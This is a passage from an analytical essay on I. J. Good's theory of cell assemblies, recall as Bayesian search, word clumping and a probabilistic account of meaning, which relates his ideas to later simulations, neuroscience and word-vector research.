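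This keeps the amount of activity steady but doesn't keep the activity in one group. Milner therefore assumed that the inhibitory cells around a neuron have fewer connections to that neuron than to its neighbours. A firing neuron then silences its neighbours but can still fire again. When signals return to the group, its members can respond, so the group keeps exciting itself.

Fatigue ends the group's activity. As its neurons tire, they fire less often and excite fewer inhibitory cells, until some neurons outside the group escape inhibition and begin to fire. Their firing adds inhibition, which silences the tired neurons nearby. Each neuron that stops leaves others with less support, so the whole group can collapse abruptly while another takes over. Milner admitted that he lacked the measurements to show that a real network would balance in this way, so he could only postulate that the relevant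 quantities had suitable values.

Good accepted the need for inhibition but worried about the shapes Milner's version allowed. If neurons tend to inhibit those near them, an assembly must look something like a three-dimensional fishing net, with the silent neurons in the holes. Good needed the cortex to hold a vast variety of assemblies, which seemed more plausible if assemblies did not all have to be nets spread across the whole cortex.

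He therefore added a central control. Penfield had proposed that an older region beneath the cortex, which he called the centrencephalic system, governs it. Good thought this proposal and Hebb's theory worked better together, though some people considered them inconsistent. When the cortex is very active, the central control sends more inhibitory signals to its inactive parts, so the assembly cannot spread. When activity is low, the control stimulates the cortex until a new assembly starts. This negative feedback, in which a system responds to a change by opposing it, would also keep the assemblies roughly equal in size.

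Milner's theory already included a source of general stimulation outside the cortex, but that source could only excite, and inhibition came from cells in each small region of the cortex. In Good's version, which he called "MARK III" after Milner's Mark II, the outside source both excites and inhibits. The same mechanism could also determine how awake a person is by changing the level of activity it maintains.

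Good did not explain how the control would inhibit only the inactive parts. One possibility is that it sends the same inhibition everywhere, and only neurons with strong support from their own assembly can overcome it. A designer could build that fairly easily, because the control would only have to measure total activity. But Good still had no proof that enough distinct assemblies could exist in one cortex, and he asked for mathematical theorems on the question.

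Good tried to connect the control with brain waves. A system that opposes every rise and fall in activity will tend to oscillate. If each assembly lasts half a second, each cycle should also take about half a second, which is within the range of the slow delta waves seen in sleep. He explained the faster alpha waves by supposing that visual assemblies last only a fifth of a second. This fit is less convincing, since Good assumed five cycles per second and adults' alpha waves usually run at 8 to 13.

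### A limit on inhibitory synapses

Good gave one example of how a quantitative theory of assemblies might begin. He assumed that every pair of neurons is equally likely to be connected, and that each neuron has *m* inhibitory synapses and far more excitatory ones. He also assumed that a single active inhibitory synapse outweighs any number of excitatory ones. Let *b* be the proportion of the cortex that is active, counting the current assembly and any subassemblies outside it.

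Each inhibitory synapse is inactive with probability 1 − *b*, so a neuron escapes all *m* of them with probability (1 − *b*)^*m*. An active neuron must escape these and also escape inhibition from the central control. The active proportion therefore has to be smaller than the proportion that escapes the *m* synapses:

*b* < (1 − *b*)^*m*, which gives *m* < log *b* / log(1 − *b*).

If neurons had more inhibitory synapses than this, less of the network could stay active. For *b* = 1/15 the formula gives a limit of about 39, but the online transcription of Good's essay has 52. It is unclear whether the mistake was in the original or was introduced later. The formula would give 52 if *b* were about 1/18.

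Good doubted that any chemical process could give each neuron the right number of inhibitory synapses without some feedback while the brain was growing. He noticed that the cortex has about 2^32 neurons, roughly the number produced when a single cell doubles 32 times. He suggested that each neuron might gain one inhibitory synapse at each generation, for a total of 31, which is below both 39 and 52. With 31 inhibitory synapses per neuron, the formula would allow up to about 8 percent of the cortex to be active. Nearby neurons would also tend to inhibit each other more than distant ones, as Milner's theory required.

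The weakest assumption is that one inhibitory signal can outweigh any number of excitatory ones. In the simpler model from Good's 1959 lecture, an inhibitory signal cancels only one excitatory signal, so a neuron could have far more than 39 inhibitory synapses and still fire. Good said the example was only illustrative and much more speculative than the subassembly theory as a whole.

### Simulations and recordings

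Programmers had tried to simulate cell assemblies before Good wrote the essay. Nathaniel Rochester and three colleagues tested the theories of Hebb and Milner on a large computer, the IBM 704. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (1956), they reported that cell assemblies formed from an unorganised net of neurons. They also demonstrated a plausible mechanism for short-term memory and showed assemblies growing and breaking into parts. But they added that the assemblies "do not yet act just as the theory requires".

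Later accounts of the work are less favourable. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) reports that Rochester's network of 69 model neurons failed to form assemblies with sustained activity. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) attributes his discouragement to the problem Milner had identified, in which activity overwhelms the network as its connections strengthen. These accounts may concern an earlier simulation that followed Hebb alone. If so, there would be no contradiction, since Milner's argument predicts that a network without inhibition should fail.

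A failure with 69 neurons would be only weak evidence against Good's theory, because an assembly that occupied a thirtieth of that network would contain about two neurons. The theory depends on assemblies large enough to contain smaller groups and to overlap while remaining distinct.

Bigger and more realistic simulations have since done better. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* lists six, published between 1986 and 2024, in which Hebbian learning produced assemblies that could store and recall memories. These assemblies behaved as attractors, meaning the network tends to settle into a learned pattern when it starts from a similar one. This supports the claim that activating part of an assembly can reactivate the whole, which the theories of Hebb, Milner and Good all depended on.

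Mathematical work has come closer to the theorems Good wanted. In *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons*, Christos Papadimitriou, Santosh Vempala and colleagues (2020) studied randomly connected networks with Hebbian learning. At each step, only a fixed number of neurons in each area can fire, namely those with the strongest input. This rule stands in for inhibition. It keeps every assembly the same size, a role much the same as that of Good's central control. The researchers showed by proof and simulation that such a network can form assemblies, copy them to other areas, and complete them from a part. It can also associate two assemblies by increasing the number of neurons they share, which resembles Good's view that associated assemblies have subassemblies in common.

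The basic model has no fatigue and no groups that outlast their assembly. In a later paper, *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain*, Max Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala found that a network could still memorise a sequence. After enough repetitions, the connections from each assembly to its successor became strong enough for the first to set off the rest in order. So a network can recall at least some sequences without subassemblies. The digits of pi are harder to recall because the same digit has to lead to different successors at different times, so the network needs some record of what came before.

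Recordings from sleeping animals support Good's conjecture about replay. In *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep*, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1994) recorded from many neurons at once in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, in three rats. Each neuron tended to fire when the rat was in a particular place. Neurons that fired together while a rat was exploring were more likely to fire together in its sleep afterwards than in its sleep beforehand. This is good evidence that the sleeping brain reactivates patterns from the day, but it does not show that half-formed subassemblies are organising themselves, which was Good's reason for expecting replay.

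The evidence from human brain imaging is less specific. Imaging shows that several kinds of memory involve activity spread over many areas of the cortex, which agrees with distributed memory. But a scanner measures the combined activity of very many neurons, so it can't show whether a particular group of them is firing as a unit. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* therefore goes too far in describing cell assemblies as verified on this basis. *Theory of Connectivity* (Li, Liu and Tsien, 2016) is more cautious, describing the cell assembly as still ill-defined and listing its size among the open questions. Good's figure of 170 million neurons per word therefore has little support beyond the punched cards.

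None of these simulations or recordings tested Good's subassemblies. The 1956 simulation came closest, because its assemblies broke into parts, but those parts did not necessarily keep firing for ten seconds and help to choose the next thought. A proper test would also have to rule out a rival explanation that Good knew well.

That explanation came from Milner, who wanted to know how one stimulus can affect a person's response to another some time later. He thought some of the neurons that responded to the earlier stimulus might still be firing, or they might have stopped and left a physical or chemical change. Hebb had favoured continued firing, but Milner preferred the lasting change and proposed that a neuron becomes easier to fire for many seconds after it receives signals that fail to make it fire. He called this priming.

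Primed neurons could do much of what subassemblies do. A neuron primed by several recent assemblies is more likely to fire than one primed only by the latest, so the next thought depends on the recent past as a whole. Good suggested that priming might last longer in some neurons than in others, which would let it record order as his subassemblies did in the pi example. He found subassemblies the more natural explanation, partly because separate groups suited his theory of probability. But he allowed that priming might be enough, and his five levels of memory included both.

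An experimenter could in principle tell the two explanations apart by recording from the same neurons for several seconds after a thought has ended. If Good was right, small groups from the old assembly should go on firing while new assemblies come and go, and the most tightly connected groups should last longest. If priming is enough, those neurons should be silent but need less input to fire again.

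## Recall as a search for the most probable memory

Good wanted subassemblies to explain both how one thought leads to the next and how a few clues can bring back one memory out of millions. He regarded recall as a special case of information retrieval, which is finding a document in a library from index terms. So he began with what an ideal library search would calculate, then asked how a neural net could approximate it.

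### Finding a memory and finding a document

Good compared long-term recall to finding the library document that best fits a customer's index terms. Someone trying to remember a name also starts from clues, such as where they met the person. Good did not extend the comparison to short-term recall. Remembering what someone said a moment ago is more like retrieving a document the customer is already holding.

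Good imagined a library in which every document has a circuit with filters tuned to its index terms. A customer's search terms go to all the circuits at once, on the "is-there-a-doctor-in-the-house" principle. Each circuit sends back energy according to how well it matches, and a master control selects the document with the strongest response. If that document isn't enough, the control disconnects its circuit and repeats the search. Ideally, the documents would come out in order of probability, and the search would stop after, say, ten documents or once their probabilities added up to more than 0.95. In the brain, the central control might serve as the master control.

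Good thought that the brain also compares the clues with many memories at once, partly because signals travel along neurons much too slowly for a mainly serial search. A brain that checked one item every thousandth of a second would need 30 seconds to go through a vocabulary of 30,000 words, and nearly three hours to go through the ten million statements that Good allowed for a lifetime's learning.

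The other reason came from the statistics of words. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its frequency rank. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had explained the law by assuming that the effort of finding the *r*th most common word in memory is proportional to log *r*. Good thought this reasonable for a parallel search, whereas in a serial search the effort would be proportional to *r*. The 10,000th most common word would take 1,000 times as much effort as the tenth in a serial search, but only four times as much on Mandelbrot's assumption. This is weaker evidence than the argument from speed, because a serial search through a well-ordered list can also take a time proportional to log *r* if each step rules out half the remaining words. Random typing also produces something like Zipf's law without any search.

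Good allowed that the search might be partly serial, since people take longer to recall less familiar memories. But he also gave other possible explanations for the delay. An unfamiliar memory may need more clues before it responds strongly enough. A wrong memory may come up first and bring wrong clues with it, which can block the right one for several seconds, or longer if the person panics. The right memory brings clues that the person could have used but did not think of, and these often make the person sure that the memory is correct, however hard it was to find.

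### Adding up the clues

Let *P*(*D*) be the probability that *D* is the document the customer wants, before the customer gives any clues. The association factor between *D* and a clue *W* is the number by which the clue multiplies this probability:

*P*(*D* | *W*) / *P*(*D*) = *P*(*D* and *W*) / [*P*(*D*) *P*(*W*)].

The logarithm of this factor is the mutual information of *D* and *W*, written *I*(*D*, *W*). Suppose that the clues are independent of one another, both among customers in general and among those who want *D*. Their association factors then multiply, so the logarithms add:

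log *P*(*D* | *W*₁, …, *W*ₘ) = log *P*(*D*) + *I*(*D*, *W*₁) + … + *I*(*D*, *W*ₘ).

Good pointed out that this is just a way of writing Bayes' theorem. He liked it because each term in the sum might correspond to a physical mechanism, such as a bond between two memory traces.

Suppose a document has a prior probability of 0.001, and each of two independent clues has an association factor of 20. Either clue alone raises the probability to 0.02. Together they raise it to 0.001 × 20 × 20 = 0.4.

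In practice, clues often overlap. Suppose that a customer who gives one of these terms is five times as likely as the average customer to give the other, although the two are still independent among customers who want *D*. The pair is then five times as common as it would be if the terms were independent among all customers, so the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.08. If the two terms always occurred together, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.02.

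Good corrected for overlap with terms that he called interactions. The interaction of *D* with two clues is the amount by which the separate clues overstate the information in the pair:

*I*(*D*, *W*₁, *W*₂) = *I*(*D*, *W*₁) + *I*(*D*, *W*₂) − *I*(*D*, *W*₁ and *W*₂).

In the example it equals log 5. With more clues, the full formula also has terms for every group of three, four and so on, with alternating signs:

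log *P*(*D* | *W*₁, …, *W*ₘ) = log *P*(*D*) + Σ *I*(*D*, *W*ᵣ) − Σ *I*(*D*, *W*ᵣ, *W*ₛ) + Σ *I*(*D*, *W*ᵣ, *W*ₛ, *W*ₜ) − …

A search can't safely ignore these corrections. In the example, a third independent clue with a factor of 20 would raise the probability to 8, which is impossible. Three clues that strong cannot all be independent in the required sense, so a search that only adds up clues will eventually overestimate probabilities by a wide margin.

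Without the interactions, the formula is what Good called a linear discriminant. For a given document, every word in the language has a weight, and the document's score is a constant plus the weights of the words the customer used. The simplest perceptrons use the same method, as did parts of some chess and draughts programs. A designer can also choose the weights freely instead of deriving them from estimated probabilities. Good cited a claim that freely chosen weights often do much better, perhaps because they can allow for some of the overlap.

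The discriminant becomes quadratic when it includes the interactions between pairs of clues. Good illustrated the need for these interactions with the two bishops in chess, which together are worth more than twice the value of one. Here the interaction is negative, so subtracting it raises the total.

The number of interactions makes this method difficult to apply. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 4.5 trillion groups of three, and each group would need its own estimate for every document. Good suggested recording, for each satisfied customer, the terms used and the document wanted. He warned against assuming that customers considered a term irrelevant because they had left it out. The records would therefore provide only some of the totals in a full table of possible term combinations. With just 100 terms, that table would have more than 10³⁰ cells per document. He proposed filling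 it in by the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as much independence as the known totals allow. But he expected the calculation to be prohibitive even for a parallel machine.

### How the network could do the sum

Good thought that the brain might avoid calculating interactions one by one, because overlaps between cell assemblies could embody them. Let *A* be the assembly for the memory, and *B* and *C* the assemblies for two clues that have just been active. The clue *B* is associated with *A* through the subassemblies that they share, which Good wrote as *A.B*. These stay active for a while after *B* stops, and they tend to set off *A*. The subassemblies shared with *C* do the same. Some may belong to all three assemblies and must not count twice, so the total force on *A* is

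|*A.B*| + |*A.C*| − |*A.B.C*|,

where the bars stand for the combined strength of the active subassemblies.

If *A* shares ten equally strong subassemblies with *B* and eight with *C*, and three of these belong to all three assemblies, the force on *A* is 15 units instead of 18. The network doesn't have to subtract the three shared subassemblies, because each one exists only once and can contribute only once.

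The central control also adds a force. In Good's first version, the strength of its connection to *A* represents the prior term, log *P*(*A*), and the assembly with the greatest total force is the most likely to fire. Recent clues count for more because subassemblies gradually become inactive. Good concluded that a person trying to remember something should hold the best clues in mind and not let weaker ones intervene.

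The expression only partly matches the probability formula, and Good called the shared subassemblies "at least analogous" to mutual information. A clue can make a memory less likely, which gives negative mutual information, but the strength of a set of subassemblies cannot be negative. Two clues also can't exert more force together than the sum of their separate forces, so the expression cannot represent the two bishops. The network might handle unfavourable clues through inhibition, and special pairs by forming a new assembly for each. Good's theory included both mechanisms, but the expression includes neither.

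The size of the cortex limits how many assemblies can interact in this way. Two assemblies with no previous association share neurons only by chance. If each occupies a thirtieth of the cortex, they have about one neuron in 900 in common. When the assemblies fire in succession, the connections among these common neurons become slightly stronger, and a shared subassembly can begin to form. Every further assembly divides the common part by 30. With five billion neurons, this gives:

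| Assemblies | Neurons common to all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 185,000 |
| 4 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 210 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.2 |

The common part shrinks to a single neuron when 30^*q* equals five billion, where *q* is the number of assemblies. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = log(5 × 10⁹) / log 30 ≈ 6.6,

or about the six and a half that Good gave as the limit. If a word occupied a fifteenth of the cortex, the limit would be about 8.2, and with a fifty-eighth it would be 5.5. The practical limit is probably lower, because one neuron is not a subassembly. If a subassembly needs at least 1,000 neurons, interactions can involve at most four assemblies. One of those is the memory itself, which leaves three clues. Assemblies that are already associated could share more neurons and so escape the limit.

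Good did not consider the limit a serious disadvantage, because statisticians usually ignore high-order interactions in experiments that vary several factors at once. He admitted that a statistician "believes or hopes" they are negligible. He had proved that the maximum-entropy principle sets a related kind of high-order interaction to zero, but nobody had investigated whether a similar argument applies to the kind in his recall formula.

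### Causes instead of clues

Good slightly preferred another measure of association. In the first version, the central control has to represent log *P*(*A*), which is a large negative number when *A* is improbable. The brain would have to add a constant to make it positive, and Good thought this would make the calculation ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors could have large effects. Since active assemblies cause others to fire, he turned to a theory of causation he had published a few years earlier.

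Let *F* be the firing of the recent assemblies and *E* the firing of a possible next one. The intrinsic tendency of *F* to cause *E* is

*K*(*E* : *F*) = log [(1 − *P*(*E*)) / (1 − *P*(*E* | *F*))].

*K* measures how much *F* reduces the chance that *E* will fail to happen. If *F* halves that chance, *K* is log 2, and if *F* makes no difference, *K* is zero. Good illustrated independent causes with a firing squad. If each of two marksmen halves the victim's chance of survival, together they reduce it to a quarter, and *K* is log 2 + log 2 = log 4. So the tendencies of independent causes add up, as the information from independent clues did in the first version.

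The central control now has to contribute only −log(1 − *P*(*E*)). This term is always positive, and it nearly equals *P*(*E*) when the assembly is improbable. Adding *K* gives −log(1 − *P*(*E* | *F*)), which increases with *P*(*E* | *F*), so the assembly with the greatest force is the one most likely to follow *F*.

Good considered using this total as the measure of association and leaving out the control. But then *F* would seem to help cause *E* even when it made no difference, and independent causes would no longer be additive. He also considered a measure, *Q*, which replaces *P*(*E*) in the formula for *K* with the probability of *E* when *F* does not occur. With *Q*, the control's contribution would have to depend on *F*, and he found it harder to see how the brain could do this.

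*K* removes the awkward constant, but it suits recall less well than Good's preference suggests. In the earlier example, either clue alone raises the probability of a memory from 0.001 to 0.02. Two independent clues together raise it to 0.4, but two independent causes of the same strength would raise it only to about 0.04, because *K* roughly adds small increases in probability. To reach 0.4, the network would need a large interaction that adds to the force, but shared subassemblies can only reduce it.

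Without that interaction, the network could choose the wrong memory. Suppose that a rival memory has a prior probability of 0.01, and that the first clue raises it to 0.1 while the second is irrelevant to it. Given both clues, the original memory has a probability of 0.4 and the rival has 0.1. But if the network simply adds the values of *K* to the control's contribution, the rival scores about 0.1 and the original about 0.04, so the network chooses the rival. *K* works well for causes like marksmen, any one of whom may be enough to produce the effect. Clues usually work together to rule out alternatives, as in Twenty Questions, and the first version represents that better.

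### Splitting words and documents into clumps

Both versions depend on estimates of association, but most pairs of words occur together too rarely for their association to be estimated by counting. If a term has never occurred with a document, simple counting gives an association factor of zero, and no number of other clues can make up for it. Good considered estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred one of the main difficulties of the subject. He hoped to do it using clumps, which are groups of words or documents that tend to occur together. A machine could then infer, for example, that "ferry" is associated with "fare" because "bus" is.

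His first method starts with a table in which each row is an index term, each column is a document, and each entry is the number of times the term occurs in the document. The computer adds a small constant to every entry, so that none is zero, and takes logarithms. It then balances the table by adding a constant to each row and each column so that they all sum to zero. This largely removes the effect of some terms being common and some documents being long. Suppose that a very small table looks like this after balancing:

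| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| synapse | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| comet | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| orbit | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The computer first divides the terms into two groups, perhaps at random, and marks one group +1 and the other −1. Suppose that "neuron", "synapse" and "comet" start at +1 and "orbit" at −1. Multiplying each row by its mark and adding up the columns gives totals of 2, 2, −2 and −2. The computer therefore marks the first two documents +1 and the last two −1. It then multiplies the columns by these marks and adds up the rows, which gives 4, 4, −4 and −4, so "comet" joins "orbit" in the −1 group. Another round changes no marks, so the computer stops.

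Each step raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The score is *x*′*By*, where *B* is the balanced table and *x* and *y* are the lists of marks for terms and documents. In this example, it rises from 8 to 16. On a real table, the process may stop at a local maximum, where no single step improves the score, although a different starting point might have led to a higher one.

The computer can then extract the part of the table for one clump of terms and its matching documents, balance it again and split it further, producing a tree of smaller and smaller clumps. But Good wanted clumps to overlap in some applications, so he suggested lowering the threshold for membership to let borderline items belong to both clumps. The same method could sort diseases, with symptoms in place of terms and patients in place of documents.

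Good acknowledged that the nearest existing method was Roger Needham's, from the Cambridge Language Research Unit. In *Applications of the Theory of Clumps*, Needham (1965) also marked the two sides of a division +1 and −1, but he used a table of similarities between items and moved one item at a time. He wanted each member of a clump to have a greater total similarity to the other members than to everything outside the clump. He did not require every pair of members to be similar, because synonyms rarely occur in the same document, though they may occur with the same other terms.

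Needham's search sometimes ended with every item on one side. Good's balancing should prevent this, since putting all the terms on one side of a balanced table gives a score of zero. Needham also found that starting with two equal halves tended to produce clumps too large to be useful. This would matter less for Good, who planned to keep splitting them.

Good was in contact with the Cambridge group before he wrote the essay. *Discussion on Paper 25* (1961) records his comments on a paper by Needham's colleague Karen Spärck Jones. He proposed calling the subject "clumpology", because he saw no theoretical reason to choose one definition of a clump and expected the subject to be largely experimental. He suggested the association factor as one measure of relevance, and recommended giving some weight to indirect links through one or two other words. He also wondered whether a single network of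 words from two languages could produce bilingual clumps for use in translation.

Neither Good nor the Cambridge group could yet do this for a whole language. In *Keywords and Clumps* (1964), Needham and Sparck Jones admitted that they could not apply their methods on a large enough scale. Good thought that the next generation of computers might be able to run his clumping procedure, and that a neural net might do the search faster by working in parallel.

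### Eigenvectors and later word vectors

Good's other method gives every term and every document a vector, or list of numbers. Multiplying the balanced table *B* by its transpose *B*′, which swaps the rows and columns, gives a square table *BB*′ that compares every pair of terms. Multiplying in the other order gives *B*′*B*, which compares every pair of documents. An eigenvector of a square table is a vector that the table only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the variation in the data.

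The two square tables have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so each pattern of terms has a matching pattern of documents. In the small example, the only such pair contrasts "neuron" and "synapse" with "comet" and "orbit", and the first two documents with the last two. In a larger table, a term's vector consists of its entries in all the term patterns, and a document's vector consists of its entries in the matching document patterns. Good proposed measuring a term's relevance to a document by the correlation between their vectors. Experiments would show how relevance relates to mutual information, and he could then use the result in his recall formula.

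He expected the amount of calculation to be "exceedingly great". Needham had also noticed some relation between clumps and eigenvectors, but he thought finding the eigenvectors of a realistic table "would almost be a research project in itself".

A similar calculation became practical about 25 years later. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) applied singular-value decomposition, which finds the same kind of paired patterns as Good's method, to tables of 5,000 to 7,000 terms and 1,000 to 2,000 abstracts. They kept only about 100 patterns. Their method can find a relevant document even if it contains none of the words in the search query. They also criticised existing systems for counting two terms that almost always occur together as heavily as two that rarely do. Good meant his interactions to correct for this overlap.

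Deerwester and colleagues dropped the weaker patterns because they regarded these as noise from people's choice of words. Good's description keeps all the patterns and gives them equal weight, so an accident in the data could count as much as a real connection. This also puts the vectors of any two terms at right angles, however similar the terms are. The vectors would therefore have been useless for comparing terms with one another, though Good wanted to compare terms with documents.

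Word vectors are more closely related to Good's associations between words. Word2vec learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg (2014) with connecting these vectors to a table of pointwise mutual information. The pointwise mutual information of two words is the logarithm of what Good called their association factor. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes word2vec's vectors as built from the leading eigenvectors of a normalised table of co-occurrences. That table is approximately the table of pointwise mutual information, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives word vectors from the association factors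 without taking the logarithm.

These similarities do not show that Good influenced the later work. Deerwester and colleagues discussed clustering, latent class analysis, factor analysis and a proposal by Koll as precedents for their method, but did not mention Good there. Researchers could also have found his measure of information elsewhere, for example in Robert Fano's 1961 textbook, which Good cited. The documented influence is that of the Cambridge group on Good, who adapted Needham's method by adding the logarithms and the balancing.

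## How the network would hold meaning

The theory of recall explains how a few clues could bring back a word or a document. But people often remember the meaning of an explanation for years and seldom remember its wording. Good therefore wanted the network to store meanings, so he had to suggest what a meaning would physically be in a machine made of artificial neurons.

### Why the machine needs ordinary language

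Good thought that any ultraintelligent machine, parallel or conventional, would have to use ordinary language with great ease. His main reason was that a human instructor would need to teach the machine quickly, and later the machine would need to teach the instructor quickly. He also expected people to want translations from it, and perhaps fine prose and poetry.

Good added that scientific imagination may depend on natural language, or on something closer to it than to formal logic. He did not explain why, but his account of words suggests a possible reason. In formal logic, a term has a fixed definition. But Good followed the philosopher John Wisdom, who pointed out that people call something a cow if it has enough of a cow's properties, perhaps none of them essential. A scientist can extend such a word to a new case, as physicists extended "wave" from water to light.

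In Good's version, an object counts as a cow if some function of the probabilities of its qualities is positive. This definition is partly circular. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four things that look like legs, and each is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something that looks like a cow. The circularity suits a network, because an active assembly can strengthen the weak subassemblies that helped to activate it.

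A program can translate up to a point without representing meaning, by looking up words, parsing sentences and using context to choose between senses. Good doubted that this would ever produce perfect translation. Even if it did, he thought the design of an ultraintelligent machine would very probably still depend on semantics, the study of meaning.

### Wordings, canonical forms and behaviour

A statement's meaning can be represented as the class of all statements equivalent to it. "The bus leaves at noon" would then mean whatever it has in common with "The bus departs at twelve" and every other rewording. Good compared this to defining the number 3 as the class of all groups of three things. This method involves only operations on language, so it might suit a reasoning machine with few senses or limbs. But rewordings are rarely exact, and a chain of small changes can end in a statement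 that means something else. The class would also be far too unwieldy for a machine to use.

A machine could instead keep one standard statement from each class. Somebody would first have to invent a "canonical language" in which every statement can be reduced to a standard form. Good thought such a language would go most of the way towards perfect translation of technical literature. But designing it would be extremely difficult and perhaps logically impossible, or "perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it", in which case the language could not help anyone build the first such machine.

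Both proposals also leave out the world that people talk about. Behaviourists brought it in by treating a statement as a stimulus and its meaning as the class of responses it produces. Good took this seriously, citing a finding that when people think of an action, electrical signals arise in the muscles that would carry it out. He thought the behavioural view would help in educating a robot, but a designer also has to decide what happens inside the machine. In his 1959 lecture, Good recalled an excellent breaststroke swimmer at his old school who was exceptionally intelligent but could not describe what he did in the water. For human beings, he thought, the main difference between understanding something and merely doing it right is the ability to put it into words.

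### Meaning as an effect on later thoughts

Good's own proposal concerns subjective meaning, what a statement means to a particular person or machine on a particular occasion. A statement sets off a sequence of assemblies, which leave some of their subassemblies active. He suggested that the statement's meaning consists of these subassemblies, and that the longest-lasting ones matter most. The active subassemblies make some later thoughts more likely and others less likely, so the meaning is also a set of tendencies to cause each possible sequence of thoughts at each future time.

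Two statements have similar meanings if they leave similar subassemblies active, or different subassemblies that have similar effects. "The bridge is closed" and "You can't drive across the river today" share few words, but either could make a driver think of the ferry.

Because subassemblies soon stop firing, they can carry a meaning only while the person has the statement in mind. The rest of the time, synapse strengths have to preserve the meaning.

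Good also gave a formula for meaning, numbered 7.1 in the essay. Let *H* be a statement, *S* the sequence of assemblies that have just fired, and *G* the person's psychological "set", or readiness to think and act in certain ways. For any assembly *A* that might fire next, the formula is

log [ *P*(*A* | *S*, *G*, *H* asserted) / *P*(*A* | *S*, *G*, *H* denied) ].

This is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that *A* fires next after someone asserts the statement divided by the probability that it fires next after someone denies it. Good assumed that the listener has no reason to doubt the speaker. The meaning of the statement is the collection of these values for every *A*, *S* and *G*. Swapping assertion and denial reverses the sign of every value, so the meaning of a denial is minus the meaning of the statement.

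Suppose *H* is "It is raining" and *A* is the assembly for "umbrella". If *A* fires next with a probability of 0.2 after the assertion and 0.02 after the denial, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm to base 10 is 1. An assembly equally likely to fire in both cases has a value of 0. The formula is a weight of evidence, the kind of score Good had used at Bletchley Park. If an observer saw "umbrella" fire, the value of 1 would measure how strongly this suggests that the speaker had asserted rain rather than denied it.

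Good's second formula, 7.2, compares the assertion with having heard nothing, which may seem more natural. But he called the result the "effectiveness" of the statement, because it depends on what the listener already believed, and he thought a person's belief in a statement should have little to do with its meaning. For example, suppose that someone who has heard nothing thinks of an umbrella with a probability that rises from 0.02 to 0.2 in proportion to how strongly they already believe it is raining.

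| Belief in rain beforehand | Probability of "umbrella" if told nothing | Effectiveness (7.2) | Meaning (7.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.038 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 0.110 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 0.182 | 0.04 | 1 |

The last column is constant because the example assumes that everyone reacts to the assertion in the same way, and likewise to the denial. Real listeners may react differently from one another. For example, someone looking at the rain may ignore the assertion and wonder why anyone would deny it. Formula 7.1 therefore reduces the influence of earlier belief but need not remove it.

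### Problems with the formula

The formula does not fit very well with the idea that a meaning is a set of subassemblies. "It is raining" and "It is not raining" would both activate the assembly for rain, and would probably leave many of the same subassemblies active. The statements would then have similar meanings, but the formula makes their meanings exact opposites. Good could answer that a few different subassemblies are enough to produce different effects. In that case, one would need to know what each subassembly does, as well as which ones are active, to judge how close two meanings are.

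Formula 7.1 also considers only the next assembly, although Good's verbal description covers the whole future. He called the formula a first approximation, and a later experiment suggests that the shortcut loses a lot. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) represented the meaning of a text by the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible continuations. Two sentences are close in meaning if the model gives similar probabilities to the same continuations. With 10 to 20 sampled continuations per sentence, the results largely agreed with people's judgements of similarity. Using only the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, worked much worse. A common word such as "The" is often the most likely continuation whatever the text means.

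Grice (1957) had published a more serious objection before Good wrote. *Meaning* criticised theories that define a sign's meaning by its tendency to produce certain attitudes in an audience. Telling people that Jones is an athlete tends to make them believe he is tall, but "Jones is tall" is not part of what "Jones is an athlete" means. Formula 7.1 has the same problem if "tall" is more likely to fire after the assertion than after the denial.

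Good suggested representing literal meaning by applying the formula only to "literal-minded" people and robots, to leave out a statement's poetic and irrational influences. This does not answer Grice, because it is neither poetic nor irrational to expect an athlete to be tall. Grice thought a speaker's meaning depends on the effect the speaker intends to produce by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Good mentioned such intentions but deliberately ignored them, which is reasonable for subjective meaning, since it can include whatever the listener infers. But a translator has to know what a statement asserts as well as what it suggests, and translation was one of the jobs Good had in mind for the machine.

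A set of subassemblies may also fail to record who did what to whom. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem for neural networks generally in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). If the thought that John loves Mary is just a set of active units for "John", "loves" and "Mary", it is the same as the thought that Mary loves John. Adding units for "John as subject" and "Mary as object" would distinguish these two thoughts, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then activate the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Giving every combination its own unit would take about as many units as there are sentences.

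Good's theory has a partial answer, since subassemblies with different lifetimes record the order of recent thoughts, as in his example of reciting pi. Order would distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but it would also distinguish "John loves Mary" from "It is Mary that John loves", which means nearly the same. The network needs some way to recognise grammatical roles, but Good had set syntax aside to keep his account of recall simple.

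### Regeneration and the economy of meaning

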